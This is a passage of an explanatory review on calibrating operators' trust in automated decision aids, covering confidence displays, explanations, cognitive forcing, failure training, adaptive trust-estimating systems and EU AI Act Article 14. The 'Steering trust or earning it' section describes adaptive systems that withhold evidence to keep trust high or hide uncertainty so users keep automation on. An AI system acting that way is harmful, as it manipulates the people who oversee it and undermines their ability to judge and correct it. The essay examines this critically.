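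Even a confidence score for each case helps only if the operator has other information to judge the output by. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust in a model that predicted incomes. The scores did not make the final decisions more accurate, probably because people knew little that the model didn't. The pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's study had other information because they could see how the aircraft responded.

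The main objection to showing operators a system's confidence is that the confidence may be misplaced. A camera system may confidently mistake a tar seam for a lane marking, and displaying that confidence makes the error harder to catch. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 papers on trust calibration and found cases where unreliable uncertainty cues led to overtrust. Such cues increased workload in some experiments but not in others. In one experiment, people took longer to adjust their trust to graded alarms than to on-off alarms, perhaps because they had to learn what each grade meant.

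### Showing what the system is doing

A display can also show what the system has detected, which mode it is in and what it will do next. If a car's dashboard shows the lane the car is following, the driver can see when it is following a tar seam instead of a lane marking. Unlike a confidence score, this kind of display can reveal errors even when the system's confidence is high.

Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested a related display with 59 drivers in a simulator, where snow reduced the car's ability to drive itself. Drivers who could see how well the car was handling the conditions took over faster when they had to than drivers who could not. They also trusted the car less and spent more time looking away from the road. Looking away more is not necessarily a problem, because the display showed them when to look back, but it would become one if the display failed.

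More information can make people worse at finding errors. In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see more of a model's inner workings were less able to detect and correct its mistakes, possibly because the detail overloaded them. A display can also mislead operators if its signal doesn't reflect the actual state of the equipment, as happened with the valve light at Three Mile Island.

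*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) concludes that, for crews who supervise autonomous ships from shore, explanations improve understanding more consistently than trust, and that transparency does not always calibrate trust. It proposes adapting the amount, timing and form of information to the risk and the operator's condition. That seems sensible, since an operator watching an empty sea can absorb more than one about to meet three ships. But it leaves the designer to decide which information the operator can do without when she has the least time to ask for it.

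### Explaining the output

An explanation should help an operator reject a wrong output by giving her a reason she can check. If the software recommends disconnecting a line because its current is 20% over the limit, she can look at the meter. If the explanation is only that the line's current was an important factor, she learns what influenced the recommendation but not whether the recommendation was right.

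Explanations often make people more willing to accept an output, whether or not it is correct. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations made people adopt more correct advice and more wrong advice, though the increase was larger for correct advice. Even with that difference, explanations could do more harm than good where wrong outputs do far more harm than correct ones do good.

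Explanations can also raise confidence without changing decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, although they had become more confident. Many participants must have been rejecting correct answers, even after seeing the explanations, because the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. People who were more confident in their initial answers were less likely to adopt a conflicting answer from the AI. The reported statistics imply that only about 27 people took part, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from explanations.

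Whether explanations help depends on the kind of explanation and the setting. Wischnewski and colleagues cite one experiment in which explanations helped only with an unreliable system, and another in which they helped less as the task became harder. The second result is discouraging because operators most need help with hard cases. Zhang and colleagues found that explaining individual predictions had no effect on calibration.

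A correct output can also come with a false explanation, and a wrong output with a plausible one. An operator who rejects a correct recommendation because its stated reason is false has reasoned well but made the wrong decision. Engineers therefore need to test explanations separately from outputs.

### Making the operator think first

Operators who see an answer immediately may judge whether it seems plausible instead of working out the problem themselves. Cognitive forcing designs interrupt this habit. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions with 199 people who chose ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. In one version, people had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion; in another, they had to click to see it; and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

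Cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chose designs by asking users which they preferred would therefore tend to choose one that reduces over-reliance less.

The method mainly helped people with a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. Operators who dislike such effort may, for example, enter a quick guess just to see the system's answer. The control room's log would then record these guesses as independent first judgments.

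The delay is a more serious drawback. If a grid operator receives 40 recommendations in a shift, waiting 30 seconds for each takes 20 minutes. That may be acceptable on a quiet day, but she can't spare 30 seconds while a fault is spreading. Designers could require the wait only for actions that are hard to undo and not urgent, such as disconnecting a line for maintenance. Even if operators then accept fewer wrong outputs, their decisions won't necessarily improve overall, because forcing people to think for themselves may also lead them to reject more correct outputs. An operator who rejected three more wrong outputs but also four more correct ones would make more mistakes than before.

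### Practising with failures

Operators who have never seen a system fail have little reason to check it. Training can give them a reason by safely exposing them to failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but their checks were still incomplete.

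In a companion experiment, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey also trained 24 people. Some experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm, and others were only told that failures might occur. Those who experienced missed alarms watched the plant more carefully and made fewer errors of omission. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no better and were just as likely to follow a wrong one, because they had learned only that the alarm could fail.

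Trust therefore seems to be quite specific to a function here. This is usually desirable, but it means that trainers must include every kind of failure they want operators to catch. They can only include failures they know about, so a new kind, such as an unforeseen sensor fault, may still get past an operator who has trained on all the others.

Seeing an aid fail a few times may have a large effect on operators. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether this was its first or second failure. Failures affected people more strongly than a record of good performance did. This helps trainers, who can't reproduce years of service in a short session. But trainees who see the system fail in every session may conclude that it fails far more often than it does, and start rejecting correct outputs. Trainers should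 therefore also tell them the real failure rate, if it is known.

The main objection comes from *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that training does not prevent automation bias. Manzey co-wrote that review and also worked on all three of these experiments, and the findings are compatible if training reduces the bias without eliminating it. None of the three experiments shows how long the benefit lasts, and a grid operator may see only correct outputs for months after training.

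Telling people about a system's weaknesses is easier than demonstrating them, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. In one driving experiment in the survey by Wischnewski and colleagues, drivers who knew what an automated car could and couldn't do trusted it more, and had fewer accidents when its capabilities were low. In the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues, one introduction told participants that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's assessment. It was the only one of five introductions that reliably affected calibration, and only when people rated individual cases. Participants did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but they had little chance to because nobody told them which assessments were correct.

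### Adding up the results

Raees and Papangelis counted how interventions affected appropriate reliance in the 22 experiments they reviewed.

| Effect | Studies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 7 | Cognitive forcing; a second opinion; explanations that set out a logical deduction |
| Negative | 5 | Difficult tasks; a poor first impression of the AI; people's assessments of their own skill |
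| None, or none stated | 6 | Explanations by example or by important features; showing the AI's uncertainty |

Several of the five negative entries are conditions that hinder good reliance, such as a difficult task, rather than methods meant to improve it. The counts also total only 18 and don't measure the size of the effects. Still, they support a rough distinction between methods that make people reason about an answer, which tend to help, and methods that only give them more to look at, which often don't.

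The finding that showing uncertainty had no effect conflicts with McGuirl and Sarter's result. The review lists only one experiment for this finding, and most of the review's participants were novices. The instructor pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's study probably knew better what to do when the aid's output was uncertain.

Wischnewski and colleagues also describe mixed results, especially for explanations, though they did not count successes and failures. Such a count would be hard to interpret because in most of the papers they surveyed, trust counts as calibrated if people trust a reliable system more than an unreliable one. Someone who rates a 90% reliable system at 99 out of 100 and a 60% reliable one at 95 meets that standard, although she trusts both too much. Only 18 of the 96 papers compared people's behaviour with what they ideally should have done. Mehrotra and colleagues, who reviewed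 work from 2012 to mid-2022, add that researchers don't share a definition of appropriate trust. Two studies that both report success may therefore have achieved different things.

### From untimed tasks to seconds

Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies, and only eight of the laboratory studies they found explicitly recruited experts. Most of the experiments on explanations and cognitive forcing had no time limit. There is little direct evidence about how these methods work for an operator with seconds to act, but some of the differences from the experiments are predictable.

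Cognitive forcing can't work when operators have no time to think. A pilot who has five seconds to obey a collision-avoidance command can't first form her own view or read an explanation. Operators can still do both outside emergencies, by working through past cases in training or by reading afterwards why the system acted as it did, and apply what they learn to the next emergency.

Displays that an operator can take in at a glance have a better chance of helping, as McGuirl and Sarter's experiment suggests. Their pilots had to respond to icing while flying an approach, and the display still helped. But an approach lasts minutes, so the pilots had time to see that a response was not working and change it, whereas a driver whose car is leaving the lane may get only one attempt.

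Expertise could improve or worsen the results. Experts have more knowledge that the system lacks, so a warning of low confidence is more useful to them, but they may also reject more correct advice. Wischnewski and colleagues mention a study in which experts were less willing than lay people to rely on automation, and the behavior of the dermatologists who kept most of their wrong first answers is consistent with this. A method that reduces over-reliance among novices might therefore be a poor choice for experts who mainly rely on the system too little.

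Experiments that last an hour also can't show whether an operator will still be reading a confidence display after thousands of correct outputs.

### Systems that adapt to the operator's trust

All of these methods treat every operator alike, although one may trust the system too much and another too little. An adaptive system estimates which is true of its current operator and adjusts what it displays. Driver monitoring systems already do this for attention, but trust is harder to estimate because it isn't visible on camera.

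Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a complete feedback loop in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*. In each mission, online participants searched 15 simulated buildings for gunmen. Half the buildings contained gunmen. For each building, a robot that was right 70% of the time recommended light or heavy armour, and the participant chose which to wear. A search took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy, but meeting gunmen while wearing light armour added 20 seconds.

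The robot could show three amounts of information. At the lowest level it gave only its finding and its recommendation. The middle level added a bar showing how much danger its sensors had registered, and the highest added seven thermal images that participants could judge for themselves. The loop then worked as follows:

1. The system watches whether the person follows the recommendation and how long she takes to decide.
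2. It treats agreement as a sign of high trust and a slow response as a sign of high workload, and updates its estimate of each.
3. When the next recommendation is ready, it considers how each level of information would probably change her trust and workload. This depends on which armour the robot recommends and whether its last recommendation was right.
4. It predicts what each level would cost in wrong decisions and in time spent deciding, and shows the level with the lowest expected cost.
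5. It observes her response, and the cycle starts again.

Akash and colleagues estimated the probabilities for this model from 196 people who had used the three levels without adaptation. The model starts with an 87% chance that a person's trust is high. Someone with high trust agrees with the robot 97.9% of the time, and someone with low trust disagrees 99.7% of the time. If the person rejects the first recommendation, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that her trust is high to:

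(0.87 × 0.021) ÷ (0.87 × 0.021 + 0.13 × 0.997) = 12%

If she accepts it, the chance rises above 99.9%. The model's measure of trust is therefore almost the same as whether she agreed last time. The Beta model of trust uses people's own ratings, but this model has no ratings to check its estimate against. Someone who distrusts the robot but chooses heavy armour to be safe looks trusting whenever the robot also recommends heavy armour.

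Choosing heavy armour to be safe was a good policy. After a recommendation of light armour, there was still a 30% chance of gunmen, so following it took 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, compared with 7 seconds in heavy armour. Someone who followed every recommendation would have averaged 8 seconds a building, so ignoring the robot and always wearing heavy armour would have been faster. Light armour could be worth the risk only if the extra information helped participants see which of the robot's recommendations were wrong.

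In two further experiments, with 100 and 97 people after exclusions, Akash and colleagues compared the adaptive system with fixed levels of information. People made the best decisions when they always saw the thermal images, but took the longest. With less information, they decided faster but made worse choices. All three versions of the adaptive system fell between the highest and lowest fixed levels on both decision quality and speed. One version led to better decisions than the fixed middle level, but people responded more slowly.

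The gain is therefore that a designer can choose how to balance correct decisions against fast ones. No version of the system beat the best fixed level of information on either correctness or speed. A system that switched between high and low information at random would also fall somewhere in between. The researchers did not test one, so it is unclear how much of the result depends on estimating trust.

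A simpler design by Okamura and Yamada provides better evidence that adaptation itself helps. Their system showed a cue only when a person relied on it while its accuracy was low, or did not rely on it while its accuracy was high. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, people who received these cues did better than people who were always shown the system's performance. However, the system must be able to measure its current accuracy, and if it could always do that, it could often correct or withhold the output instead.

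### When the estimates go wrong

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) shows how difficult it is to estimate both a user's trust and a system's trustworthiness. Its chatbot testbed calculates a score for each, compares them, and responds when the gap is too wide. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps. A hidden experimenter sometimes made the chatbot's answers worse or better and entered a judgment of the change by hand.

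The trustworthiness score started at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general knowledge test. Users' initial trust was lower, so the testbed classified them all as trusting too little before the chatbot had answered any questions. But a general knowledge score is weak evidence of how well a model interprets employment law, and some of those users may have been right to be cautious.

The users' trust score did not change in 16 of the 25 cases where the experimenter made the answers worse. When the testbed detected overtrust and showed only a fixed warning to check the answer, the trust score stayed the same in 21 of 26 steps. Correcting the answer narrowed the gap between the trust score and the system's score in all six cases of overtrust, partly because a correction automatically raised the system's score. Ding and colleagues present the testbed as a way to find design faults rather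 than as evidence that it improves trust, and it controlled no physical process. An experimenter typed in the software's performance, but a grid operator's version would need to measure it on the present network.

### Steering trust or earning it

A system that can estimate an operator's trust can also be used to influence it for reasons other than accuracy. In the control loop by Akash and colleagues, a mistake wasted only four seconds when the robot recommended heavy armour, so the control policy always acted to increase trust. In some of these cases it showed the participant the least information because that was the surest way to keep trust high, so her trust in the robot depended partly on not seeing the evidence.

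It could do little harm in that game. But the maker of a partly automated car might prefer drivers to leave the system on, and could tune the same kind of loop to hide uncertainty that would make them switch it off. Wischnewski and colleagues distinguish warranted trust, which rests on what a system can do, from trust that comes from its reputation or human-like manner. Apologies raise a similar problem. In one experiment they describe, a system with unchanged software came to seem more honest and well-meaning, though not more capable, after it apologised or promised to do better.

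The objection doesn't rule out adaptive systems, since every display steers the operator to some extent, and a fixed display can hide evidence too. A designer can answer much of the objection by letting the operator call up the full information at any time and by telling her that the display changes and why. The system's goal matters most. Lowering the operator's trust whenever she is about to accept a wrong output increases the system's reward if engineers reward correct decisions, but not if they reward agreement or hours of use.

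### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable those people to understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system.

These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from December 2027 to uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, including safety components in the supply of electricity, and from August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. For cars, aircraft and ships, the Act mostly leaves such requirements to the separate laws on those vehicles, so Article 14 will not directly govern lane keeping or collision warnings.

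Awareness is a weak standard if a maker can meet it with a one-sentence warning on the screen. In the process-plant experiment, participants who had only been told that the aid might fail missed more faults than those who had seen it fail. The chatbot's users saw a warning that the system could make mistakes, and their trust scores rarely changed. Article 14 also calls for measures in proportion to the risk, so regulators could ask for more. For instance, they could ask the maker of grid software to plant wrong recommendations among correct ones in a realistic exercise with working operators, and to report how many of each the operators accepted.
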